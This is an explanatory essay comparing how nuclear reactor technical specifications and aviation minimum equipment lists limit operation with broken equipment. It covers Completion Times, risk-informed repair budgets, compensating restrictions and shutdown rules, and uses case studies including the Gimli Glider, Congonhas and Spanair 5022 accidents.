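Reactor specifications traditionally give each fault a fixed Completion Time, such as 72 hours for a core cooling train. These times came from operating experience, risk insights and engineering judgement, according to the NRC's *Final Revised Model Safety Evaluation*, a template its staff use when approving a newer way of setting them.

The judgement has produced a small set of standard values, much as in aviation. The NRC's *An Approach for Plant-Specific, Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (2011), a guide for licensees that want to change their times, lists the normal choices as 8, 12, 24 or 72 hours, 7 days or 14 days. The NRC advises licensees to stay with these because they make scheduling work and checking compliance much simpler. It also asks for consistency between entries, so that a plant with several trains out never has longer to act than a plant with one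 out.

The clock starts at discovery, so the first day counts toward the limit. The NRC's *Completion Times*, written for a spent-fuel storage cask in the same format as reactor specifications, applies the original deadline to a second component that fails while operators are still dealing with the first, unless the entry allows separate clocks. If the limit is seven days and the second component fails on the sixth, operators have one day left to repair both. Without this rule, a series of overlapping faults could keep the equipment out of compliance indefinitely without anyone missing a deadline.

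A fixed time takes little account of the rest of the plant. Operators get the same 72 hours to restore a cooling train whether everything else is in good order or mechanics are also working on a system that would matter in the same accident. The limit may be too short for a plant in good order and too long for one with several weaknesses.

### Limits that are too short

A shorter limit on repair time can make a plant less safe. If a repair would take longer than the limit allows, the licensee must hurry the work or shut the reactor down. Hurrying makes mistakes more likely, and a shutdown disturbs the plant and relies on some of the safety equipment that may be under repair.

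The NRC came to this problem partly through testing. In 1983 it set up a staff task group to study surveillance requirements because it was concerned that the tests themselves might be harming safety. According to an NRC letter about the new standard specifications, the group's report, NUREG-1024, identified the need for many of the improvements that the NRC and the industry later made. The NRC expected the new specifications to reduce testing at power and "action statement-induced plant transients", which are disturbances caused by a shutdown or other change that the specifications require. The letter supports the view that NRC staff saw forced shutdowns as a real drawback, but an expected improvement is weaker evidence than a count of shutdowns avoided or repairs botched.

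The NRC kept adjusting the rules. Under its 2011 guide, an acceptable reason to request more time is that a repair may take longer than the specifications allow. In a Federal Register notice, the NRC (2006) addressed TSTF-426, a proposal to modify conditions that lead to "exigent plant shutdown", an urgent shutdown at short notice.

The cooling trains from the start of this section show how waiting for a repair can be safer than shutting down. Suppose the 72 hours have run out and the mechanics need another four days. Staying at power for those days adds about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ to the chance of an accident without cooling. If shutting down and restarting the reactor carried a one-in-a-million chance of damaging the core, shutting down would be about nine times as dangerous as waiting. The one-in-a-million figure is an assumption, and the result could be the opposite at a different plant. The NRC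 calls the risk of shutting down and restarting the transition risk, and suggests that licensees assess it when the calculated risk of a longer repair time is close to or somewhat above the agency's guidelines.

The comparison has a weakness as a rule for when to shut down. If the mechanics ask for four more days at the end of the first four, the comparison gives the same result, because it leaves out the risk already taken, and it would do so again four days later. A plant that relied on it alone might never shut down, so regulators need a limit that does not restart whenever someone asks for more time.

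A licensee may ask for a longer limit because breakdowns are hard to repair quickly, then use the extra days for scheduled maintenance that it used to do with the reactor shut down. The transition-risk argument does not justify taking equipment out of service for this maintenance, since the plant would not have shut down just to do that work. The NRC asks licensees to consider how moving the work affects risk during shutdown as well as at power, since it may leave less work for the shutdown. It also asks whether they would voluntarily take equipment out of service when they expect bad weather.

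### Completion Times calculated from risk

Probabilistic risk assessment offers a way to match the time allowed out of service to the fault. Its main output is the core damage frequency, the estimated number of accidents per reactor per year that would seriously damage the fuel in the core. A frequency of 10⁻⁵ a year means an average of one such accident per 100,000 years of reactor operation. Analysts also calculate a large early release frequency, for accidents that release a large amount of radioactivity soon after they begin.

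The NRC's formula for the risk of a single outage has the same form as the sum at the start of this section. Analysts calculate the core damage frequency with the equipment out of service, subtract the normal frequency, and multiply the difference by the length of the outage. A licensee can use this result to support a request for a longer fixed time, or it can start from an acceptable amount of risk and solve for the length of the outage.

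Under a risk-informed Completion Time programme, licensees can calculate a repair time based on the plant's current condition. The Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry body, described the method in NEI 06-09, which the NRC accepted in 2007 with some conditions. A licensee can add the method to its own licence using TSTF-505, a model set of changes to plant specifications. In the NRC's example, the operators find one part of a system inoperable and have the usual seven days to repair it. If they need longer, they may use the calculated time, up to a maximum of 30 days from the original failure. If the part is still inoperable when that time runs out, they must start shutting the reactor down.

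Suppose the licensee may add no more than 10⁻⁵ to the chance of core damage in a single outage. This is a round figure for illustration, and an actual programme also limits the risk of a large early release.

- If the broken equipment adds 4 × 10⁻⁴ a year to the core damage frequency, the budget lasts 0.025 years, or about nine days.
- If it adds 10⁻⁴ a year, the budget lasts about 36 days, which the programme cuts to 30.
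- If it adds 10⁻³ a year, the budget lasts less than four days, but the fixed seven days are still available.

The third case shows that the calculation mainly benefits the licensee, because under the specifications it can lengthen the fixed time but not shorten it. In the NRC's example, the calculation is optional, and operators may use the fixed seven days even if a calculation would give less. A separate NRC rule offers some protection by requiring licensees to assess and manage the added risk of maintenance work.

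The cooling train from earlier adds only about 10⁻⁵ a year, so the same budget would last a whole year, and the 30-day cap sets the limit instead. The cap looks arbitrary in terms of risk, but it keeps a plant from running for months without a safety system merely because the system counts for little in the plant's risk model.

Operators must also recalculate the time when the plant changes. They do this before taking another component out of service, or within 12 hours of an unexpected failure, or within the fixed Completion Time if that is shorter. Suppose that the equipment adding 4 × 10⁻⁴ a year has been out for five days when another failure raises the added frequency to 10⁻³ a year. The risk accumulated over those five days has used a little more than half of the budget, and the rest will last about 40 hours instead of the four days the operators had expected. If the new time is shorter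 than the time that has already passed, they must begin the shutdown steps.

A budget alone would permit a very dangerous state for a short time. Equipment whose loss added 10⁻² a year, for example, could stay out for almost nine hours. The NRC therefore does not allow a calculated time when a system already cannot do its job, such as when both trains of a two-train system are out. It also allows calculated times only in operating modes that the plant's risk assessment covers.

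The programme shifts some responsibility from the regulator to the plant. The NRC approves a method for calculating the time rather than a fixed time that it can check against the clock. The licensee then does the calculation, perhaps during a repair it wants to finish. The licensee may not change its methods beyond what the NRC has approved, and its model must match the plant as built and operated. But an inspector who doubts a result still has to examine a risk model as well as a logbook.

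Adoption was slow at first. The NRC announced the first widely available version of TSTF-505 in March 2012, then found problems while reviewing applications from individual plants and suspended its approval in November 2016. A revised version followed in July 2018. By 2021, the standard specifications for Westinghouse plants offered the calculated time as an alternative to the 72 hours for a cooling train. That year the NRC also issued a new edition of its guide on risk-informed changes, *An Approach for Plant-Specific, Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (2021), which was still the latest edition listed in April 2026. It also began a process for judging the safety impact of individual issues, open to licensees that already had approval under TSTF-505. These decisions are evidence that the NRC trusts the method more than it did in 2016. They provide little information about how often operators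 run past their fixed times, or by how much, which one would need to know to judge the effect on safety.

### What the calculations depend on

A calculated time is reliable only if the risk model behind it is. The NRC expects the model to include fires, floods, earthquakes and high winds as well as equipment failures, unless the licensee can show that leaving one out would not affect the decision. The licensee has to make up for a model's shortcomings with cautious assumptions, reasoned arguments or extra safeguards. The NRC also rejects changing specifications on the basis of a risk assessment alone. It wants several layers of protection to remain in place because neither a risk model nor a conventional analysis can include a failure that nobody has thought of.

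Common-cause failure can greatly shorten the permitted time. When one cooling train fails and nobody yet knows why, the other may have the same fault. If there is a 10% chance that it does, the chance that the second train will fail when needed rises from 1% to about 11%, and the added risk of the outage becomes about 11 times as large. Under the illustrative budget, the permitted time would fall from a year to roughly a month, before the cap is applied. Finding out why the first train failed may therefore limit the risk as much as repairing it quickly.

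If a licensee has not finished checking for similar faults when the fixed Completion Time runs out, the NRC requires it either to include the higher chance of common-cause failure in its calculation of the longer time or to take extra measures that the calculation does not already count, such as protecting the remaining equipment. If it chooses the extra measures, it may keep the longer time without estimating how much risk they remove.

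Limiting the length of each outage also does not limit the number of outages. A plant that used the whole illustrative budget twice a year would add 2 × 10⁻⁵ to its yearly chance of core damage without breaking the limit either time. The NRC asks licensees that want a longer Completion Time to estimate the change in yearly core damage frequency as well as the risk of one outage. EASA's equation accounts for the frequency of outages directly, because a higher failure rate gives a shorter maximum time.

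Neither industry's time limit covers the period before anyone knows about the fault. If the automatic start of a core cooling pump fails at some random point between its 18-month tests, and nothing else reveals it, the fault will have lasted nine months on average before the 72-hour Completion Time begins. A good risk model includes this hidden time when estimating the pump's reliability, but only more frequent tests or better monitoring would shorten it. In aviation, the count depends on when someone records the fault, so a pilot who notices a problem on Monday and records it on Tuesday gives the aircraft an extra day.

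## Writing the compensating restrictions and the rule for stopping

A time limit caps how long an item can stay broken but doesn't change the added risk in each hour. Regulators reduce that risk with compensating restrictions, which are limits or extra procedures that make up for the lost equipment. They also decide in advance what people must do when the time runs out or no entry covers the fault.

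### Four ways to make up for lost equipment

EASA recognises four means of keeping an aircraft acceptably safe with an item broken, and a manufacturer may combine them.

| Means | Example from EASA's model entries |
|---|---|
| Tighter operating limits | With no autopilot, single-pilot commercial flights stay under visual flight rules |
| Transfer of the function to working equipment | Satellite communication backs up the one remaining HF radio |
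| Operating procedures | Before each flight, someone checks old navigation data against current information |
| Maintenance procedures | Mechanics disable a faulty autopilot so that it cannot engage |

The second and third can give pilots work that a machine used to do, so EASA accepts them only if the changes to the crew's workload and training are acceptable.

The entry for the navigation database combines several of these means. The database stores the positions of beacons and waypoints and the published procedures for airports, and it needs regular updates. EASA treats an out-of-date database as inoperative, even if it seems to work normally. An aircraft that can navigate by conventional radio aids may fly without the database for ten days under category C if the crew ignores it, has current charts for the whole route and tunes the necessary radio aids by hand. A second variant lets an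 airline keep using the old data for ten days. Before every flight, someone must verify the stored positions and frequencies that the route needs, and the crew must tune by hand any radio aids that have changed. EASA put this variant in category A, which means the airline cannot extend the ten days, to limit how long aircraft fly with outdated data on routes that depend on the database.

Reactor entries also contain restrictions, although the one for core cooling has none. One entry in the NRC's standard specifications for Westinghouse plants covers a control rod that is out of line with the rest of its group. Within an hour, the operators must verify that they still have enough margin to shut the reactor down, or begin adding boron to restore it. They must reduce power to 75% or less within two hours and check the shutdown margin again every 12 hours. Within 72 hours they must measure how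 power is distributed in the core, and within five days they must confirm that the safety analyses remain valid for running in this state. The power cut comes before the slower analysis so that the plant is protected in the meantime. The entry sets no deadline for realigning the rod, but if two rods are out of line, the operators can't keep running at reduced power and must reach hot standby within six hours.

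### Maintenance and operating procedures

On a master list, the letters (M) and (O) mean only that a procedure must exist. The airline supplies it, and the FAA reviews it when deciding whether to approve the MEL.

Mechanics normally carry out an (M) procedure, such as locking a valve shut before the flight. An airline may qualify other staff for simpler tasks, but the FAA wants mechanics to do anything that needs specialised skill, tools or test equipment. An (O) procedure can apply to planning the flight as well as flying it. If a GPS unit fails, for example, the flight plan may have to go back to following airways, and either the crew or a qualified dispatcher can submit it. The airline is responsible for the result, whoever does the work.

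Flight planners also need to know about the restriction. The FAA wants the release, the document that authorises a flight, to include the MEL information, and wants planners to account for any limits, such as those on altitude, fuel, weight and weather. If a crew defers an item after the release has gone out, the airline must have a way to amend the release.

An MEL may contain the full procedure or refer to another manual that does. In the FAA's example, the entry requires mechanics to lock a start valve closed according to the current version of a numbered task in the maintenance manual. The airline can later change that task without asking the FAA to approve the MEL again, though the FAA must have approved or accepted the manual. This avoids a new approval for every minor edit, but it also means the method of making the aircraft safe can change after the inspector has judged the deferral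 acceptable.

### Conditions that people can check

The FAA also rejects MEL entries that allow an item to be inoperative "provided procedures do not require its use" or that merely call for alternative procedures. Such vague conditions would leave the captain to work out at the gate what they mean, which should already be clear from the MEL. Two captains could reach different answers, and it would be hard to show afterwards that either had broken the rule. The altitude limit in the earlier example of distance measuring equipment avoids this problem.

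The FAA's drafting advice also covers smaller ambiguities. An altitude limit should include the words "or below". If an item may be inoperative under either of two sets of conditions, the airline should write out each set in full instead of joining them with "or", so that nobody combines half of one set with half of the other. A proviso that requires another item to work should use the exact title of that item's entry.

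Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) applies similar tests to its operating rules. *Limits and conditions for nuclear safety (Operating Rules)*, ONR's guidance for its inspectors, reissued in May 2026, calls for rules written as limits or conditions, separate from the instructions for carrying them out. For example, the maximum number of cans in a plutonium glovebox (a sealed cabinet for handling the material) is an operating rule, while the steps for moving cans in and out are an operating instruction. Aviation puts conditions and procedures in the same entry, but the (M) and (O) symbols partly serve the same purpose.

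Operators must be able to measure what the rule limits. A safety analysis may depend on how much heat passes through the surface of the fuel cladding, but ONR wants the rule to use pressures and temperatures that operators can read. It discourages complicated logic and words such as "approximately". It wants rules to allow for instrument errors and drift, because otherwise a plant could be in breach while its readings show compliance.

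ONR's glovebox example shows how large the margin can be. Suppose the analysis shows that four canisters are safe but cannot show that five are. The rule for normal operation then allows one canister, safety measures prevent more than two, and the safety limit is four. An operator who mistakenly adds a second canister has broken a rule but is still well below the safety limit.

A single limit that covers every case must suit the worst one, so a simple rule will sometimes forbid a safe arrangement. ONR accepts this and prefers one bounding rule to several slightly different ones. The risk-informed Completion Times described earlier give operators more flexibility, but they depend on a calculation that is harder to check.

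Two of ONR's tests concern whether people can follow the rules. The safety case, the argument that the plant is acceptably safe, should provide evidence that operators can complete any required action properly and in the time allowed. The set of rules must also be small enough for them to manage. ONR tells inspectors to challenge rules that serve commercial targets and to watch for "temporary" rules that have lasted a long time.

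### One emergency diesel generator out of service

A reactor needs electricity to run its safety pumps and valves, and can normally get it from the grid. If the grid supply fails, diesel generators start automatically and typically have about ten seconds to reach the required voltage and frequency. In the standard Westinghouse design, each of the two trains of safety equipment has its own generator.

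The Technical Specifications Task Force (TSTF), a joint body of the industry's owners' groups, presented the entry for one failed generator to the NRC in August 2011. The standard wording in TSTF's *Compliance and Safety Concerns with Required Actions* (2011) gave operators these tasks and times.

| Required Action | Completion Time |
|---|---|
| Check the circuits that bring power from the grid | 1 hour, then every 8 hours |
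| If equipment on the other train is also inoperable, declare its counterpart that relies on the failed generator inoperable | 4 hours from discovery of both faults |
| Determine that the working generator does not share the fault, or start it as a test | 24 hours, though plants may use another value |
| Repair the failed generator | 72 hours |

If the operators miss any of these deadlines, they must have the reactor in hot standby within six hours.

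The grid check comes first because losing the grid would now leave the plant with only one generator. The check keeps a dead circuit from going unnoticed for days while the plant runs, though it cannot prevent a storm from bringing down a power line.

The four-hour action covers a combination of failures in the two trains. Suppose generator A has failed and cooling pump B is out of order. Pump A still works, but only while the plant has grid power. If the grid fails, pump A will stop and the plant will have no working cooling pump. After four hours, the operators must treat pump A as inoperable too. The plant then has no operable pump, and the entry for the cooling system will usually require a shutdown.

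### Whether the other generator has the same fault

The third action addresses common-cause failure, which can make the remaining generator far less reliable than it looks. In *Q89 — EDG Common Mode Failure TS 3.8.1.1*, a question on an unofficial study site for reactor operators, a relay fails in one of a plant's three diesel generators, and the other two contain the same model of relay. Because the supervisor cannot rule out a shared fault, the plant must run both remaining generators by six the next morning and repair the first within three days.

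According to TSTF, the standard specifications have required some form of this check since the mid-1970s. In 1984 the NRC chose 24 hours as a reasonable time for confirming that the other generator was unaffected. In 1994 it recommended doing the test within eight hours, but excused plants that had taken the generator out for planned maintenance or had traced the fault to a support system or a part they could test separately. The improved standard specifications returned to 24 hours and left out those exceptions.

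TSTF objected that a plant may not know the cause of a failure within 24 hours and then has to assume the most likely one. In its example, the operators complete their assessment on time, but 30 hours after the failure they find they had the wrong cause. The deadline for the common-cause check has passed, so they must start shutting down, even though they have 42 hours left for the repair and the second generator may be working. Some plants avoid this by always starting the second generator. TSTF argued that frequent starts may wear it out, and that a successful start does not prove it will work next time, since contaminated fuel might not stop a generator until it had run for hours.

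TSTF found no case in the event reports for 2005–2010 in which the second generator had the same fault as the first. In one case, the test start showed that the second generator was broken for an unrelated reason. Plants told TSTF that they entered this condition about 27 times a year per reactor, or about 14,000 times over five years for the 104 US reactors then operating.

These figures suggest that shared faults are rare, but they are weaker evidence of the test's value. Plants enter the condition for planned maintenance as well as breakdowns, and they can check for a shared fault by analysis without starting the second generator. If they had started it all 14,000 times, and one start in a hundred had failed, they would have found about 140 failures. They found only one, which suggests that they ran the test much less often, that the generators were much more reliable, or that the reports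 missed some failures. TSTF also represents the companies that would benefit from dropping the requirement.

TSTF proposed either starting the 24 hours when someone identifies a possible shared cause, or removing the action and relying on the general duty to investigate significant failures. It acknowledged that each plant's own quality programme would control the timing under the second option. The drawback of both is that a plant might run longer with one generator out before anyone established whether the other was sound.

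### Several failures at once

The FAA gives airlines only general advice about combinations of deferred items, which is that staff should consider the combined effect of all of them and of possible further failures in flight. It warns that a broken component in one system can affect another system, or make it unsafe for part of that system to be out too. For some known interactions, an entry may require the crew to treat a second item as inoperative even if it works. If a broken flight director, which shows pilots how to steer, also affects the autopilot, the autopilot entry applies too. The captain, the dispatcher and the mechanics have to notice problems with other combinations themselves.

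Nuclear rules are more specific because so many safety systems depend on shared services. If one train of cooling water fails, every pump it cools becomes inoperable, and operators would have to follow a separate action table for each. Under LCO 3.0.6 in the NRC's standard specifications, operators follow only the support system's actions if equipment is inoperable solely because a support system with its own LCO has failed.

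This exception could hide a serious problem if the other train also had a fault, so operators must check whether the plant has lost a safety function altogether and, if it has, follow the actions for that loss. The exception also stops applying when the support system's actions require operators to declare other equipment inoperable, as the four-hour action for the diesel generator does.

An exercise on the same study site, *JPM SRO-A3 — Determine Technical Specification Action for Inoperable Component*, shows how hard this can be. A reactor at the Salem plant in New Jersey is at full power, and one diesel generator is out for scheduled maintenance, with 60 hours left to restore it. At 7 a.m. a charging pump, which feeds water into the coolant system, trips. The crew starts another pump and the plant stabilizes. The pump's own entry allows 72 hours for repair.

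According to the site's notes, *S1.OP-SO.DG-0005 — EDG Operability Determination*, the supervisor must also realise that the failed pump is the counterpart of equipment that relies on the unavailable generator, so the four-hour action applies as well. In another case in the notes, a service water pump is out, but the four-hour action does not apply because enough pumps remain for both cooling loops to be operable. The supervisor must know which generator supplies which equipment and how many pumps each system needs to tell the two cases apart.

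LCO 3.0.4, described earlier, restricts moving the plant into a new mode with something already broken. An individual entry may specifically permit such a move. The rule does not block mode changes that are part of a shutdown, because otherwise a broken component could prevent the plant from reaching a safer state.

### When no entry applies

LCO 3.0.3, the general shutdown rule, applies when operators have not completed the required actions, when no action covers their situation, or when an entry refers them to this rule. They must begin shutting down within an hour and reach hot standby within 7 hours, hot shutdown within 13 and cold shutdown, with the coolant at or below 200 °F, within 37. If they fix the problem before then, they may stop the shutdown.

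The PWR Owners Group gives the example of accumulators, tanks of pressurized water that empty into the reactor if it loses coolant. The specifications had an action for one inoperable accumulator but none for two, so a plant with two out had to follow the general rule. A 1980 version of the shutdown steps gave operators one hour to reach hot standby, six more to reach hot shutdown and another 30 to reach cold shutdown. The current schedule also totals 37 hours, but it allows six more hours for the first step, when the reactor is coming down from power.

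The general rule does not apply once a reactor is in cold shutdown or refuelling, because the plant cannot be shut down any further. The specifications instead restrict the work under way. With the reactor shut down, one diesel generator must still be operable. If it fails, the operators must immediately stop moving recently used fuel, stop any operation that could bring the reactor closer to restarting its chain reaction, and begin restoring the generator.

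An aircraft has a simpler end state. If an item fails before take-off, the aircraft must return to the gate or ramp for repair if the FAA-approved MEL has no entry for the item, or if it has one but the weather, the aircraft's weight or its fuel would make the flight unsafe.

### Choosing where to stop

ONR also weighs the risk of shutting a reactor down against the risk of briefly running it outside normal limits, and it counts extra work for the operators as a drawback of shutting down. In its example, a reactor normally has four emergency feed pumps available. The specifications might allow one pump to be out for perhaps 24 hours, with a limit on power or more frequent checks of other systems. They might allow a second to be out for a shorter time, also with conditions, before requiring a controlled shutdown.

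The industry has tried to make the general shutdown rule less abrupt. The PWR Owners Group proposed allowing a 24-hour delay in certain circumstances, so that a plant could make repairs, prepare for an orderly shutdown or ask the NRC for relief. The standard text of 2021 still required operators to begin the shutdown process within an hour. TSTF-426, the change mentioned earlier, took another approach by adding specific entries for faults that would otherwise fall under the general rule. The NRC offered it in 2006 to plants designed by Combustion Engineering.

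A longer delay gives operators more time to find the fault, but it also keeps the plant at power in a condition that nobody analysed when writing the specifications. A specific entry is safer in this respect because engineers assessed the fault before allowing the extra time.

Regulators can also choose a less drastic end state. Cooling a reactor completely adds steps, and in a pressurised water reactor the operators have to stop removing heat through the steam generators and switch to another set of pumps. An NRC training manual for General Electric plants describes changes to many entries that let a plant remain in hot shutdown. TSTF proposed a similar change for some pressurised water reactors, making hot shutdown the preferred end state.

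The relaxation was meant for plants coming down in power, but it created a loophole for plants starting up. A plant could now stay in hot shutdown indefinitely with certain equipment broken, and LCO 3.0.4 allows a plant to enter any mode where it may stay indefinitely. A plant in cold shutdown could therefore have heated up to hot shutdown with that equipment out of service. In July 2009 the NRC asked TSTF to prevent this, and under the revised entries, operators may not use that part of LCO 3.0.4 to enter hot shutdown.

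### Two landings with one thrust reverser deactivated

A restriction can also create new ways for people to make mistakes. A thrust reverser directs an engine's thrust forward after landing to help the wheel brakes slow the aircraft. Airlines may fly with one reverser out of service once mechanics have deactivated it. The pilots then have to land with two engines that respond differently to controls they normally move together.

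On 9 July 2006, an S7 Airlines Airbus A310 landed at Irkutsk in Russia with its left thrust reverser deactivated. It ran off the end of the runway and hit a concrete barrier and buildings, killing 125 of the 203 people on board. The Interstate Aviation Committee, which investigates air accidents in Russia and several other former Soviet states, found that the captain had inadvertently pushed the left engine's throttle forward while operating the right engine's reverse lever, so the left engine drove the aircraft forward as the crew tried to stop. It also found that the co-pilot had not adequately monitored the speed and the engines, and that the crew had enough time to recognise the problem.

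On 17 July 2007, a TAM Airbus A320 landed on a wet runway at Congonhas airport in São Paulo with its right thrust reverser deactivated. It left the runway, crossed a road and hit a building, killing all 187 people on board and 12 on the ground. The flight data recorder showed the left thrust lever moving to idle and then to reverse, while the right lever stayed in the climb position. The right engine therefore kept pushing the aircraft forward. The spoilers, panels that rise from the wings to put more weight on the wheels, did not deploy, and the automatic brakes did not operate.

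CENIPA, the Brazilian air force's accident investigation centre, could not establish why the recorder showed the right lever in that position. The pilot may have left the lever there by mistake, or he may have moved it correctly and a fault in the position-sensing system sent the wrong signal to the engine controls. CENIPA thought pilot error more likely because such a fault is very improbable, but it did not treat the error as proven.

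Airbus had already changed its procedure for landing an A320 with one reverser deactivated. Under the old procedure, pilots moved both thrust levers to idle and then put only the lever for the working reverser into reverse. Under the new one, they moved both levers into reverse, as on a normal landing. Pilots are less likely to get the new procedure wrong, but it added 55 metres to the calculated landing distance. Two earlier A320s had overrun runways with one reverser deactivated and a thrust lever above idle, at Bacolod in the Philippines in 1998 and at Taipei in 2004.

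The new procedure was in force at São Paulo, so changing the wording did not prevent the accident. If the pilot left the lever in the climb position, he followed neither version. If the sensing system failed, no wording would have helped. Irkutsk is stronger evidence that the restriction can contribute to an error, because the investigators linked the captain's mistake to landing with one reverser deactivated. The two accidents alone don't show how large the risk is, because that also depends on how many crews landed safely in the same condition.

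EASA's analysis of the next worst failure could miss this kind of problem, because a pilot can move the wrong lever by mistake without any equipment failing. The assessment of crew workload may catch it, but these landings added little work, and the danger came from a small change to a fast, practised movement. Simulator trials with crews who have just flown several normal landings would test such a restriction better than reading it at a desk.

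## Recognising the fault and picking the right entry

A restriction protects an aircraft only if it matches the fault. Pilots and mechanics usually start with a symptom, such as a blank display or an odd reading. They must work out what has failed to find the right entry, and they often have less than an hour. If they get the cause wrong, the aircraft may be unsafe to fly even if they follow the entry exactly.

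### A deferral step by step

On 22 July 1983, during a routine check in Edmonton, Air Canada staff found all three fuel gauges blank on a Boeing 767. The aircraft flew the next morning under the airline's minimum equipment list and ran out of fuel that evening on a later flight. Judge George Lockwood investigated for the Canadian government, and his *Final Report of the Board of Inquiry* (1985) describes the decision to defer the repair in unusual detail.

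The mechanic in Edmonton, Conrad Yaremko, carried out the steps in roughly this order.

1. **Diagnosis.** The gauges take their readings from a processor with two channels, either of which is normally enough. Yaremko had seen the same fault on this aircraft before. He found that he could bring the gauges back by pulling the circuit breaker for channel 2, so the aircraft now had one dead channel and three working gauges.
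2. **Finding the entry.** Item 28-41-2 allowed one channel to be inoperative if someone confirmed the fuel load after each refuelling, either with measuring sticks or from the amount delivered. The flight management computer also had to show the fuel quantity.
3. **Doing the procedure.** Yaremko and a colleague read the sticks, which pull down from under the wings.
4. **Marking the item.** He put yellow tape marked "inoperative" on the breaker and another piece above the gauges, telling the crew to see the log book.
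5. **Informing others.** He wrote up the fault in the log book and entered it in a computer system that told other airports about deferred faults. The next crew's flight plan also mentioned it.
6. **The captain's decision.** He discussed the fault with Captain John Weir, who could have refused the aircraft. Weir satisfied himself that the flight was legal and checked the fuel calculation.

The FAA's current guidance sets out much the same steps, including a placard on the broken item. Its definition of "inoperative" also covers equipment that does not consistently work within its approved limits. A gauge that works intermittently is therefore inoperative, even if it is working when the mechanic arrives.

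### From one dead channel to three blank gauges

The gauges worked normally on the flight to Montreal. The Board of Inquiry's *The Factual Circumstances of the Accident* (1985) explains how they went blank again on the ground.

Yaremko's log entry recorded that he had found the gauges blank, that channel 2 was at fault and that he had pulled its breaker, but not that the gauges had come back. The entry puzzled Jean Ouellet, a technician sent to measure the fuel in Montreal, because he had been taught that if one channel failed, the other took over without anyone pulling a breaker. While waiting for the fuel truck, he pushed the breaker back in to run the processor's self-test, and the gauges went blank.

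Ouellet decided the processor needed replacing, but Montreal had no spare. The fueller's arrival distracted him and he forgot to pull the breaker out again. The yellow tape was still on the breaker, because it could be pushed in without removing the tape. The aircraft was now in a condition that the list prohibited, but its labels and paperwork still described the permitted one.

Pulling the breaker again would probably not have restored the gauges. Expert evidence suggested that someone had to pull both breakers and then reset only channel 1, and the log did not record that sequence. A mechanic in Ottawa, the next stop, pulled the taped breaker, but nothing changed, so he pushed it back in.

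Captain Robert Pearson, who was taking over the aircraft, had already spoken to Weir near the airport car park. Weir remembered a general conversation about a fuel system problem. Pearson came away believing that the gauges had been blank for at least a day and a half. He then saw a taped breaker, the log entry, three blank gauges and a flight plan that mentioned the processor, all of which fitted that belief. Nobody told him that the gauges had been working when the aircraft landed.

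### Overriding the list

Pearson consulted the list. Item 28-41-1 required at least two of the three gauges to work, and he testified that he knew the aircraft was not legal to fly under it. He flew anyway because he thought the airline's maintenance control centre had a fuller master list and could authorise flights that the cockpit version did not allow.

Pearson said a technician told him the centre had cleared the aircraft. Both technicians denied it, and Lockwood made no finding on who was right. The centre had given no such clearance and had no power to do so. Only the regulator can approve a departure from the list, according to SKYbrary's *Minimum Equipment List (MEL)* (2025).

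Pearson's belief had some basis in experience. The inquiry found that the airline had occasionally granted illegal relief before the accident, and Pearson told an investigator that pilots were often told, without explanation, that an aircraft was legal. Anyone who has seen several such exceptions may reasonably assume the next one is routine.

The right to refuse did not help either. Pearson, Ouellet and a second technician on the aircraft, Rodrigue Bourbeau, all had the authority to ground it, but each thought that somebody else had already decided the question. Bourbeau had never seen an aircraft leave with blank gauges in his years at Air Canada, but he assumed that the control centre knew about the fault. He looked only at the entry cited in the log, not at the one above it that prohibited the flight.

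### The fuel calculation

The measuring sticks were a check on working gauges in Edmonton, but in Montreal they became the only way of knowing how much fuel was on board. Lockwood pointed out that nobody had intended crews to rely on this calculation, because an aircraft without gauges should not have been flying.

The sticks measured depth in centimetres, which a table on the aircraft converted to litres. The crew then had to convert litres to kilograms, the unit used on the new 767s but not on most of the airline's other aircraft. The fueller gave them a factor of 1.77, which converts litres to pounds. The right factor for kilograms is about 0.8.

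| Step | As calculated in Montreal | Correct figure |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel already on board (7,682 litres) | 13,597 "kilograms" | 6,180 kg |
| Minimum fuel for the flight | 22,300 kg | 22,300 kg |
| Fuel to add | 8,703 "kilograms" | 16,120 kg |
| The same in litres | 4,916 | 20,036 |

The fueller rounded the result up to 5,000 litres, so the aircraft left with a little over 10,000 kg, less than half of what it needed. None of the four men working on the figures had been trained in the conversion, and the airline had not clearly assigned it to either the pilots or the mechanics. Pearson checked the arithmetic, which was correct. A cruder check would have caught the conversion mistake, since a litre of jet fuel weighs less than a kilogram and 7,682 litres therefore cannot weigh 13,597 kg.

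Pearson asked for another measurement in Ottawa, but the fueller there supplied a factor of 1.78. The result was over 20,000, about what the crew expected after the short flight, and they accepted it. Repeating the calculation did not catch the error because everyone used the same wrong factor.

The first low-pressure warnings came that evening at 41,000 feet. Both engines soon stopped, and without them the electronic displays went dark. Pearson, who was also a glider pilot, landed the aircraft on a disused military airfield at Gimli, Manitoba, and everyone on board got out safely.

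The airline's lawyer argued that the gauges, the list and the manual fuel check had failed through unrelated events. Lockwood disagreed, because the loss of the gauges had led people to the list, and relying on the list had led them to the manual check. He also rejected the popular explanation, a metric mix-up, as too simple. The aircraft ran out of fuel because of the wrong conversion factor, but that could happen only because people had misunderstood the fault and flown without gauges.

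### Spanair flight 5022

At Gimli, someone who knew the aircraft's real state could have found the right entry in a minute. The Madrid accident of 20 August 2008 is more troubling because the mechanics found an entry that appeared to fit.

The crew of a Spanair MD-82 had taxied out when they noticed that a probe measuring the outside air temperature was reading far too high, so they returned to the stand. The probe's heater, which keeps ice off it and should run only in flight, was running on the ground. The minimum equipment list allowed flight with the heater inoperative if the aircraft avoided icing conditions, which was easy in Spain in August. The mechanics cut the heater's power by opening its circuit breaker, and the aircraft left again.

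On the second attempt, the pilots did not extend the flaps and slats, the wing surfaces that let an airliner fly at take-off speed. A warning should have sounded when they advanced the throttles, but it did not. The aircraft stalled just after leaving the ground, and 154 of the 172 people on board died.

The heater and the take-off warning both depended on a relay that signals whether the aircraft is on the ground or in the air. If the relay was wrongly signalling flight, it would have turned the heater on and kept the warning silent. Spain's accident investigators considered this plausible link between the two faults but could not establish conclusively why the warning failed. The immediate cause of the accident was still the pilots' failure to set the flaps.

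Even so, the case exposes a weakness in any list organised by item. The heater entry covered whether the aircraft could fly safely without a heater, which it could. But this heater still worked and was running at the wrong time, which pointed to a fault in whatever controlled it. Switching the heater off removed the only visible sign that something else might be wrong.

A list works well when staff know what they have lost, but when they have an anomaly they don't understand, it gives them a quick way to stop investigating. Engineers could add a proviso requiring mechanics to find out why a heater is running on the ground, but only if they had thought of that failure when writing the entry. A general rule would be easier to write. It would require a diagnosis before anyone defers an item that is doing something it should not do, though an item that has simply stopped might not need one.

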